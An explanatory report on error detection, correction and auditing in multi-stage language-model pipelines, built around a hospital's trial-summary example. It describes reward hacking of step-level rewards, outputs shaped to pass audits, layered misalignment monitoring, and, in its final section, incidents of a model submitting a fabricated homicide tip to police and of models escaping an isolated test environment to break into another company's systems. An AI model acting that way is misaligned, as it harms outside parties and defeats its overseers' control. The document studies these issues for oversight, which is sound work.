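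In the most encouraging human study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the steps. However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The graph might have made students better at checking, or just more likely to call a solution wrong.

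The students also had to say which step was wrong, and rejecting everything would not help them do that. They located the error 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. This is decent evidence that the interface helped people find errors, though we can learn almost nothing from it about false alarms.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, got a different result when they tested 50 people on six ways of laying out a solution. Three of them show the pattern:

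| Layout | Preferred by | False-alarm rate | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The series of subproblems is the layout most like a pipeline. More participants chose it as the best layout for locating errors than chose any other, but they also saw the most nonexistent errors in it. Each error rate is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and participants could compare the layouts because they saw the same problem in all six. A third study, *ReTrace* (2025), doesn't settle the question. Its diagrams helped people understand a model's reasoning, but its questions were so easy that people judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with every display, including the raw text.

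The findings may conflict because Zhou and colleagues' interface divided up the text and also kept the original problem beside the solution, with each quantity in the same colour in both places so that readers could match them quickly. Lim and colleagues varied only how the model organised its solution. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that the hospital should put the passage next to the table and use the same colour for the treated group's numbers in both.

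### Tools that mark suspect steps

Instead of leaving readers to search every step, a program can point them to the likely errors. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that does this for long reasoning texts. It works as follows:

1. It splits the text into sentences and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "let us consider this approach".
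2. A language model identifies which earlier sentences each remaining one depends on.
3. The tool searches the web for evidence on factual claims. It marks a claim as a suspected error if the sources contradict each other or if it finds none.
4. A language model translates the logical steps into formal statements, and a solver checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
5. The interface shows suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that build on them.

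The team tested the tool on 13 texts with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. Its recall, the share of wrong sentences it marked, was 0.80. Its precision, the share of marked sentences that were wrong, was 0.31. In a text with ten wrong sentences, it would therefore mark about eight of them and about 18 correct sentences. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong gave a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.43.

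The designers favoured recall, reasoning that a reader can dismiss a false mark faster than they can find an unmarked error in a long text. That is reasonable if the reader checks every mark. But the labels also include mistakes that the model later corrected, so a correct mark may point to an error that no longer matters.

The evidence for ReasonDiag, like that for *AI Chains*, is a rating. Sixteen people tried the tool and gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers did not compare how many errors people found with and without it. They also did not test whether people check unmarked steps less carefully, though these include about a fifth of the wrong steps. The green check marks in Magentic-UI are a reason to worry that people do.

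Even the human labels behind such tests are uncertain. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked which steps were wrong in 50 failed agent runs. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. This disagreement limits how closely a tool can be expected to match the labels.

### When the reader is another model

A hospital with thousands of trial reports might have a second model check the first one's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this checking role and found a problem other than the obvious one, which is that a detailed account of careful steps would fool the checker.

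Each of the 19 test items was a restaurant recommendation that had to meet several requirements, such as price and service. The overseer received the candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and the recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When there was a violation, the reviews always included the one that exposed it. The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice, from no account to a detailed one in which the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement that its recommendation broke.

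The overseer models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail, and nearly always named the right requirement. But detailed accounts made them reject more sound recommendations too. When the reviews carried no restaurant names, the average share of sound recommendations rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models could still tell good recommendations from bad (d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7), but their criterion had moved towards rejection (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59).

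The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate was 58% with no account and 96% with the account that contained the false claim. Its stated confidence was almost as high when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer flagged that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, this objection disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. In three of the five models, though, false alarms still rose as the account became more detailed. The equivalent fix in the falls pipeline would be to pass on "12 of 100 treated patients fell" instead of "12 of 100 fell".

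Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Chen and colleagues calculate the errors for 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, without names on the reviews. With no account, the overseers would miss 7 faulty recommendations and reject 195 sound ones. With a detailed account, they would miss none and reject 300 sound ones. The detailed account prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss might be that bad if a summary tells nurses that a helpful treatment is harmful. But someone would have to recheck 60% of the sound summaries, which is much of the work the overseer was supposed to save.

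The near-perfect hit rate would probably drop in harder cases, because the evidence against each faulty recommendation was always in a short list in front of the overseer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed long runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases.

People and models may also be good at finding different errors. In three experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the team's specialist agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person was more likely to notice from a plot that a result made no physical sense.

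## How errors are corrected between stages

Suppose a reviewer at the hospital compares the passage with the table and notices the swap. It is better to correct the error in stage two, where it began, than only in the summary. Rewriting the summary to give 12% for the treated patients and 20% for the controls is the quickest fix, but it would leave the wrong table and the ratio of 1.67 in the run record, and anyone who used them later would repeat the mistake.

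### Repairs for the swapped table

| Repair | Which trials it helps | What to rerun for this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the table | Only this one | Stages three and four |
| Change stage two's prompt | This one and later ones, if the model follows the new wording | Stages two to four |
| Split stage two into smaller stages | This one and later ones, if the new stages work better | The new stages, then three and four |
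| Add a check in code | Any with an error the check can detect | Stages two to four, if the table fails the check |
| Add a human gate after stage two | Any with an error the person notices | Stages three and four, if the person changes the table |

Editing the table is the most reliable way to correct the error for this trial, provided that the later stages have no other source for the numbers. The edit won't prevent the same error in the next report that lists the controls first.

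A new line in the prompt, such as "match each number to its group before you fill in a row", might help there. Since nobody can predict the effect of new wording by reading it, the hospital would have to test the changed prompt on reports with known answers, including some that the old prompt handled correctly. It would also have to decide whether to regenerate existing summaries.

The hospital could split stage two into two calls, one that copies each number with the words that identify its group ("20 of 100 controls") and one that puts the rows in order. A reviewer could then see whether the model misread the passage or misplaced a number it had read correctly, but the split adds another interface where information can get lost.

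The swapped table is in the correct format, so a check in code has to test more than the format. If stage two puts a quotation from the trial report beside each number, a program can check that the quotation appears in the report and contains the name of the group. A row for treated patients with the quotation "20 of 100 controls" would fail. The check needs no model call, so the hospital could run it on every stored table that has quotations and redo only the failures. It would not work on a report that calls the groups "arm A" and "arm B".

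With a human gate, the pipeline stops after stage two until a person approves or changes the table. The later stages haven't run yet, so a correction creates no extra work for new trials. However, the hospital needs someone to spend time on every report, including those with no errors.

Some stages don't need a model. A program can divide 0.12 by 0.20 without error, so stage three could be ordinary code. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) does something similar in a system that drafts whole systematic reviews. A program copies the results from the statistical software's output files into the manuscript, so the model can't invent them.

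### Finding the stage to repair

With a larger pipeline, it may not be obvious which stage to change. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a procedure for finding out. They worked at Ought, a research organisation that was developing Elicit, an AI assistant for reading scientific papers. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a simple pipeline, such as one stage that selects a relevant paragraph and another that answers from it.
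2. Run it on several papers for which the right answers are available.
3. Score the results.
4. For each wrong answer, read the inputs and outputs of the stages to find where the error began.
5. Improve the failing stage by splitting it, rewording its prompt or giving it more context or examples. Then return to step 2.

They compared the final versions with the simple pipeline that Elicit used at the time:

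| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

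In 51 of the wrong answers about how well participants kept to the treatment, the pipeline reported that the paper did not mention this when it did. In all 51 cases, the selecting stage had picked a paragraph without the information. The answering stage's output was correct for the paragraph it received, so rewording its prompt would not have helped. The team replaced the selection method, which raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and then added examples of good answers to the answering stage, which raised it to 70%.

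From the records, the team could also see which changes had made little difference. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, the new pipeline examined each group in the trial and also asked about every paragraph separately, but nearly all the improvement came from the questions about paragraphs. A short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on the same task, though only 10% on describing the placebo. When the team added a stage to discard less useful paragraphs, accuracy on identifying the groups fell from 78% to 70%.

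The model in these experiments dates from 2022, and current models can read a whole trial report at once. The results are therefore better evidence for the method of diagnosis than for how much a pipeline would gain today. The method also requires correct answers for comparison, so the hospital would need staff to extract the numbers from a sample of reports by hand.

### Replacing an old output with a corrected one

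After a correction, the run record contains two tables, and later stages must use the right one. Rosen and Rosen propose a data model for this, in which a system keeps selected intermediate outputs as durable "artifacts". Each has a declared type, an internal structure, an address and a version. It also has a list of the outputs it depends on and a status that shows whether it is current, and later stages can use it directly. A correction to the falls table would work like this:

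1. The record contains passage:v1, table:v1, comparison:v1 and summary:v1, all of them current.
2. The reviewer saves table:v2 and marks it as superseding table:v1, which stays in the history but is no longer current.
3. The system follows the dependencies and invalidates comparison:v1 and summary:v1.
4. Stage three uses table:v2 to produce comparison:v2, with a ratio of 0.60. Stage four uses that to produce summary:v2.
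5. Passage:v1 stays current because it does not depend on the table.

Some new outputs should not replace earlier ones. If the trial's researchers later publish two-year results for falls, a table of those results belongs beside the one-year table. Rosen and Rosen call this an additive update. If a system treated the reviewer's correction as additive, the original and corrected tables would both be current, and stage three might use either. Where only one version should be current, Rosen and Rosen want the system to report the conflict instead of silently choosing a version.

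They also suggest a way to measure whether a system revises the right things. If R is the set of outputs it revised and G the set it should have revised, then:

precision = |R ∩ G| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|

In the falls example, G contains the table, the comparison and the summary. Someone who fixes the table and the summary by hand but forgets the comparison gets a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3. Rerunning all four stages gives a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. Rerunning stage one is wasteful and also risky, because the model might copy a different passage.

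One repair can also undo another. Suppose a reviewer corrects this table by hand in May, and in June the hospital improves stage two's prompt and reruns every trial. The rerun would create table:v3, which would replace the reviewer's correction if it automatically became current. Under Rosen and Rosen's scheme, the hospital could set a rule that a version approved by a person stays current, but someone has to think to add it.

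Rosen and Rosen have not tested how this design affects the quality of people's work. They acknowledge that a table can have a version number and still be wrong, and that keeping too many artifacts makes review harder. They advise keeping an output separately if later stages will use it, a person will want to check it, or it is likely to change. The falls table meets the first two conditions.

### How errors add up

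A pipeline can be inaccurate even when each stage is accurate. If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong, the pipeline is right in 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 59.9% of runs. With four stages, as in the falls pipeline, the figure is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81.5%.

Suppose a person at a gate catches and corrects half of one stage's errors, roughly the share of wrong answers that people caught when they checked a web agent's work. The stage's accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the ten-stage pipeline's accuracy rises to 0.975 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 61.4%.

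| Gates, each catching half of one stage's errors | Accuracy of the pipeline |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9% |
| One | 61.4% |
| Five | 68.2% |
| Ten | 77.6% |

So one gate adds only about 1.6 points, but it adds more at a weak stage. If one of the ten stages is right only 80% of the time, the pipeline's accuracy is 50.4%, and a gate there raises it to 56.7%.

These figures assume the person never changes a correct output into a wrong one. If the person did so for 2% of correct outputs, the accuracy of a 95% stage would become 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.025 = 95.6%, and most of the benefit would disappear.

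The assumption that stages fail independently is also doubtful, because a badly written trial report is likely to cause errors at several stages. If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time, the pipeline's accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if no two stages fail on the same report, to 95%, if all ten fail on the same reports.

Lin and Yeh do the same calculation for meta-pipe, which has ten stages, and argue that 60% substantially overstates the problem because people correct some errors along the way, the statistical software does not make the mistakes a language model does, and many errors do not lead to others. Lin and Yeh have not measured the true figure.

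Correlated errors are more dangerous when a stage and its checker share them. Suppose a model swaps the rows in 5% of reports. If the swaps are random, two separate attempts will both be wrong in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of reports, and comparing them will expose nearly every swap. If the order of the groups in those reports causes the swaps, both attempts will be wrong on the same 5% and the comparison will expose nothing. Meta-pipe has one model screen every paper twice and requires a minimum level of agreement. Lin and Yeh note that this measures how stable the decisions are, not how good they are.

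A different checker is not guaranteed to be independent either. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes "double blindness", in which a web page and the model reviewing it both reflect a law or medical guideline that has since changed. The system therefore treats selected recent changes as a reason to send a page for checking against official sources.

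### What gates and checks do in working systems

Meta-pipe requires a person to define the research question, resolve disagreements in screening, choose the type of analysis, grade the quality of the evidence and interpret the results. It has no such mandatory decision at data extraction, where a table swap would occur, although in Lin and Yeh's overview of the stages a person does review flagged items there. The flags come from range checks, consistency checks and the model's own uncalibrated confidence scores, so a swapped table could easily go unflagged.

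Lin and Yeh call the gates "trust-building mechanisms" and say that whether human oversight improves or degrades accuracy is still an empirical question. They point to otto-SR, a more fully automated system that reproduced 12 published reviews with 93.1% accuracy in data extraction. Meta-pipe has no accuracy results yet.

Möller's audit shows how much work a human review gate can create. It covered 56,198 pages from 84 websites or parts of websites of German health insurers. Fixed rules and a cheap model sorted the pages, and a language model reviewed 18,215 of them in detail. The system produced 35,998 records of passages that might need attention and sent 21,452 of them for case review. A person must check the quotation, its context, the relevant source and the counterarguments before any claim about a particular page or insurer is made public. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the queue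 would take about 3,600 hours.

Before that, a program checks whether the passage quoted in each record appears in the page's text. It found the passage for 31,347 records, or 87.1%. This check takes little compute and can catch invented quotations, but Möller stresses that it confirms only that the words are there.

A gate also cannot correct what an earlier stage has filtered out. Möller had another model check 300 of the pages that had not received a detailed review, and it flagged a possible problem on 100 of them. He chose pages that were more likely to have problems, so this rate can't be applied to the other 37,683, but it does show that a "low priority" label doesn't mean a page is sound. The audit has no human judgements to compare with, so nobody can say how many errors the system found or missed. Two models given the same 182 cases agreed on 75.8% of them, which again measures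 only consistency.

Even when a later stage detects a problem, it may not be able to fix it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* tested a pipeline on 60 cases based on consumer complaints, with the evidence intact, compressed, incomplete or contradictory. Counting only outputs in the required format, the audit stage flagged the damaged evidence all 141 times. The escalation stage that followed was supposed to restore a successful result, but did so in none of 112 cases.

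The zero is less striking than it looks, because a stage counted as successful only if the model's own output gave a positive judgement of validity. Every correctly formatted output from intact evidence met this criterion and none from damaged evidence did, so the measure may mostly record whether the model considered the evidence adequate. A stage that rightly refused to draw a conclusion would count as a failure. Still, the result is consistent with the fact that a stage with only damaged evidence can report the damage but can't undo it without the original document or a person who has it. If a check in the falls pipeline rejects the table, it should therefore send the work back to stage two with the passage, not on to stage three with a warning.

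### Supervising the process or the outcome

So far the repairs have left the model itself unchanged. Developers can also train models to make fewer errors, and they have to choose whether to reward good steps or good final results. Reppert and colleagues' workflow put into practice an argument for rewarding steps from Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022. They call a system process-based if it follows steps that people can understand and if people supervise those steps directly. An outcome-based system learns from how well its final results score. Their argument has five premises:

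1. For some important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, results come too late or cost too much to train on. If developers can break these tasks into short ones, people can demonstrate and judge the short ones.
2. Any score for outcomes is a stand-in for what people want. A capable enough system trained on the score will eventually find ways to raise it that people would not want, such as tampering with the measurements.
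3. A system is less able to do this if each part has a role that people understand, if people judge each part by that role, and if little of the computation is hidden.
4. Both approaches are hard to abandon once established, but outcome-based training more so. Developers can nearly always improve a score by training all the parts together, after which the parts no longer have separate meanings.
5. It is still undecided which approach the most powerful systems will use.

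They conclude that developers should learn to build process-based systems now, so that the option exists when it is needed.

In the falls pipeline, outcome supervision might mean rewarding summaries that nurses rate highly. The swapped summary reads as well as the correct one, so it would earn the same reward. Process supervision would mean grading the table against the trial report, which would expose the swap.

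Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, gives the most detailed criticism, mainly of a version by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk. In that version, an AI thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. People sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses only their judgement of that step. Byrnes accepts that this avoids rewarding an AI for harmful things it did unnoticed in the world, but he has several objections to relying on it for more than that.

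Each step that people can read is produced by thinking that they can't read. Calling the whole thing a process is therefore "almost a shell game", and people can only hope that the hidden part matches the readable part. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose keeping the hidden parts small. Byrnes says this would ease his worry about treacherous behaviour, but he doubts that an AI restricted in this way could do much that is useful.

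Judging steps also creates a score that a system can game. Training would favour proposals that look good to the people judging them, including persuasive explanations that those people cannot check. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than an AI that seeks power in the world, but it weakens the contrast in the second premise. He adds that an AI might learn aims that fit its training but diverge from it in new situations, and supervising steps does not prevent this.

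His strongest objection is how much work the judging would take. Suppose an AI is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The judge would need to know nearly everything about the project so far to tell whether this is the best next step or one of a thousand similar but useless ones. Similarly, when an AI proposes to look something up because it is uncertain, the judge can't tell whether it really is. An AI trained this way would also not learn to take good actions when its judges don't understand the reasons for them.

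How much this matters depends on the task. Someone can check the falls table in a minute by reading one passage, without repeating the trial. For the long-range forecasts that Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted to improve, checking could take much more effort. Byrnes warns that his view rests on a particular expectation about how advanced AI will work and might not apply to language models.

### From rewarding steps to rewarding answers

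Early experiments favoured process supervision, at least in mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback. According to Reppert and colleagues' review, feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct but required more labelling.

OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning With Process Supervision* (2023) reported a clearer advantage from judging each step. OpenAI trained two reward models, which score another model's work. One learned from judgements of each step and the other from whether the final answer was right. OpenAI then generated many solutions to each competition problem and had each reward model choose the best. The model trained on steps chose correct answers more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. OpenAI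 called this a "negative alignment tax", because the method it considered safer also performed better. It said nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

Developers of reasoning models then had success by rewarding answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the reward. DeepSeek trained instead on whether the final answer was right. Step-level rewards failed for large-scale training, but DeepSeek still considered them good for choosing among finished solutions. OpenAI had tested them for that purpose, so the two results do not contradict each other.

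*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a way of calculating the reward that penalized responses more heavily the more steps they had. The model eventually wrote everything as one very long step, so there were no longer separate steps to judge.

Outcome rewards have their own limits. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates them as harder to exploit than process rewards, but this is because a program can compare the answer with a known correct one, and a policy recommendation often has no such answer. An outcome reward also doesn't identify which step went wrong. Recent work tries to combine the reliability of checking answers with feedback on individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) adds rewards for steps while keeping the final-answer check as the reliable signal. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models from several families got better at judging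 the steps of mathematical solutions even though their training rewarded only outcomes. If that holds for other tasks, developers could get a step checker without paying people to label steps.

Reppert and colleagues predicted that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". They were largely right about training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. A pipeline can still have readable stages when each model learned from outcomes, because the pipeline's designer decides what passes between the calls.

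However, optimising the prompts can bring back the pressure that Stuhlmüller and Byun described. If an optimiser such as GEPA is given a score only for the summary, it can choose prompts that produce a table that helps stage four but no longer matches its column headings. The hospital can guard against this by also scoring the table against the trial report.

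## Who keeps the record and who may read it

A reviewer can correct the falls table only if the hospital kept it. Suppose the incorrect summary goes out in March and a physiotherapist asks about it a year later, when the employee who ran the pipeline has left and the provider no longer offers the model. The result is auditable if an outside auditor can work out from the run record alone, without rerunning anything, why the summary reports that the treatment increases falls.

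### What the auditor needs

| Field | Entry for the falls pipeline | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The exact file of the trial report | Did the report itself have the numbers the wrong way round? |
| Assembled prompts | The full message sent in each of the four calls | Did stage three also receive the report? |
| Model and settings | Provider, model version, temperature, random seed | Which other summaries came from the same set-up? |
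| Outputs | Passage, table, comparison and summary, with any discarded attempts | At which stage did the groups change places? |
| Tool results | The calculator's answer, if stage three uses one | Did 1.67 come from a program or from the model? |
| Checks | Each check that ran on the table, and its result | Did a check pass the table, or did none run? |
| Human actions | Who approved the table, when, with what on screen | Could the reviewer have seen the swap? |
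| Links | The version of each output that the next stage used | Did the summary come from the original table or a corrected one? |

With all of this, the auditor can trace the swap from the summary back to stage two. If the record of the human gate shows that the reviewer had only the table on screen, the auditor also knows why the gate failed.

It is easy to leave discarded attempts out of the record. Suppose the software rejected stage two's first table because of a formatting fault and kept the second, which has its rows in the wrong order. If the first table had them in the right order, the step is unstable, and that needs a different fix than if the model misreads every passage of this kind.

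Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give a similar list for AI-generated reports in general, including tool calls, data transformations, seeds, configurations and execution logs. They mention three ways to produce such a record: extracting it from the finished text, having the model write it alongside the text, or having the software store each event as it happens. The last is clearly the best for the falls pipeline, because the model that swapped the rows then has no part in recording what it did.

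Even so, readers of the record have to take some entries on trust. The hospital, for example, usually knows the model version only because the provider reports it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is in use, lists false claims about which model is running among the threats these schemes must withstand.

### What logging software stores

Few organisations write their own logging software. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does. It represents each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time, labelled values and a link to the operation that triggered it. One run of the falls pipeline would produce a span for the whole run and one for each model call.

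OpenTelemetry has conventions for generative AI so that tools from different companies use the same labels. The labels cover the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped. They also cover the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. In the 2025 version, these last three are optional, and logging tools should leave them out unless the developer turns them on, because they may be long and contain sensitive information. A developer can also store the text elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span.

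With the default settings, the hospital would therefore have five entries, one for the run and one for each call, but no table. The auditor could establish that stage two ran at 10:14, took three seconds and produced 60 tokens. These details help identify a slow or expensive step, but finding the swap requires the text, which someone has to decide to keep before the first run starts.

There are decent reasons for the default. The falls pipeline reads published trials, so storing everything harms nobody, but in a similar pipeline for patients' notes, every prompt would be a medical record that needs protection. The provider may also hold a copy. Ansari describes proposals to require companies that supply computing power to keep records for regulators, and notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. He also considers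 the law on such monitoring less developed than the technology.

### Too many records to read

If the hospital summarises 2,000 trials, it will have 8,000 stage outputs. A text search can find every table that contains the number 20, but it can't identify the ones where 20 is in the wrong row.

Newer tools use a language model to search transcripts. With Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, a person describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a model returns the passages that seem to match. The hospital could ask for runs in which the passage and the table assign a number to different groups. The model misses some cases and flags others wrongly, so a person still has to read the passages.

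AI companies have a larger version of this problem with their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system that uses probes on the model's activations, then a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a response by people. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and audits samples of current traffic. The layers save people's time, but people may never see a case that an early layer misses, which is one reason for the audits.

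#### Random samples

The simplest alternative is for a person to read a random sample. Suppose 2% of the 2,000 summaries, or 40, contain a swap. If a reader checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one swap is about

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If the reader notices every swap in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is 64% for n = 50 and 95% for n = 150. A reader who notices half of them, roughly as people did when checking a web agent's answers, is in effect looking for a fault in 1% of summaries, so the chance for n = 150 falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

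A random sample can show whether there is a problem but is little help in fixing it. On average, the 150 summaries would include only three of the 40 swaps. Once the reader has found one and traced it to a passage that lists the controls first, it makes more sense to search for every passage like it.

#### Verification graphs

Qian and Ge propose a more systematic way to choose what to check. They would turn each AI-generated report into a verification graph, which breaks the text into separate claims and links each claim to its evidence and to the other claims it depends on. The graph also contains the record of how the system produced the report and an estimate of the resources each check would need.

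In their illustration, an AI agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, 5.8 points above a baseline of 52.3. Both scores are real, but the baseline came from a different version of the test, so the comparison is invalid. The audit goes as follows:

1. The graph contains three claims: the method's score, the baseline's score and the gain. The third depends on the other two.
2. It links the scores to the lines of output they came from, and to the settings that name the test data for each run.
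3. The auditor can afford either to open five pieces of evidence or to repeat the experiment once.
4. Taking the cheap checks first, the auditor confirms both scores and then compares the settings, which name "test" for one run and "test_v1" for the other.
5. The auditor rejects the third claim after about three seconds of checking. Repeating the experiment would have taken about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and would have confirmed the 58.1 again.

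The same thing could happen with the falls summary, since a rerun might swap the rows again and appear to confirm the result. In a graph, the claim that 20 of 100 treated patients fell would link to the passage, where "20 of 100" appears next to "controls", so nobody would need to rerun anything to find the error.

Qian and Ge separate three costs: making a report checkable, doing the checks, and finding out whether the checks deserve trust. They want the auditor to choose the checks that give the best chance of a correct verdict while keeping each cost within its own budget:

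maximise E[AuditSuccess], subject to Costⱼ ≤ Bⱼ for j = R, C, T

Here R, C and T stand for representation, checking and trust, and an audit succeeds if it detects a serious flaw or accepts a sound report. The budgets are separate because there is no natural way to convert an hour of a statistician's time into hours of computing. The graph must also preserve, to a set standard, the report's real structure of claims and support.

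That last condition is the hardest to meet, because the system under review often produces the claims, citations and logs that go into the graph. Training or optimisation can teach it to produce ones that pass inspection, even without any intent to deceive. A poor extractor can also drop a claim or attach the wrong evidence. Qian and Ge accept all of this, and their paper is a research agenda with invented numbers, not a test of a working system. They suggest comparing audits with and without graphs on reports that have planted flaws, natural flaws or no flaws. Until somebody does that, the argument for starting with the links that take the least effort to check is sensible but unproven.

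### What European law requires

The hospital may keep records because it wants to, but the European Union's AI Act also makes record-keeping a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The main provisions are these:

| Provision | Duty | Does it reach prompts and intermediate outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and major changes and monitor how it works in use. | It does not name them. A stage's output would count if it is relevant to one of those purposes. |
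| Article 13 | Whoever supplies the system must give the organisations using it enough information to interpret its output, including how to collect and read the logs. | It contains no general duty to hand over prompts. |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. | It refers to the output. Readable stages are one way to comply. |
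| Articles 19 and 26 | Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. | It applies to whatever the logs contain. |
| Article 21 | Suppliers must give the logs they control to an authority that makes a reasoned request. | The same. |

Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the supplier has to judge which events are relevant. A log with times and error codes but no text might satisfy a lenient reading of the article, but a stricter reading is more plausible for a pipeline, because nobody could identify the risk in the swapped table from the running time.

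Records kept for only six months would also have been gone by the time the physiotherapist asked her question, a year later. Six months is the minimum, and the Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose. A hospital that uses its summaries for years would therefore have good reason to keep the records as long as the summaries.

A tool that summarises published trials for staff is probably not high-risk under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Medical devices can also qualify as high-risk through a separate route, and a pipeline that recommended treatment for individual patients might count as one. The Act also has rules for general-purpose models based on the computing power used in training, but as Ansari points out, those thresholds don't depend on how anyone runs the model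 afterwards.

The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act, since much of the published guidance still gives the original dates.

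### Records that nobody read in time

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips about the case. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28.

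The log had therefore contained the false tip for 72 days. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9, along with other unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police had flagged the tip as spam, never passed it on for investigation, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

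The prompt was also part of the problem. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in a form. Someone reading them before the test might have noticed the gap, but it is much easier to notice afterwards, if someone opens the log and reads the tip alongside the prompt.

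A more serious case occurred at OpenAI in the same month. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. In its technical report, the company says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. According to Davies and Bearman, it has also said that its system for monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

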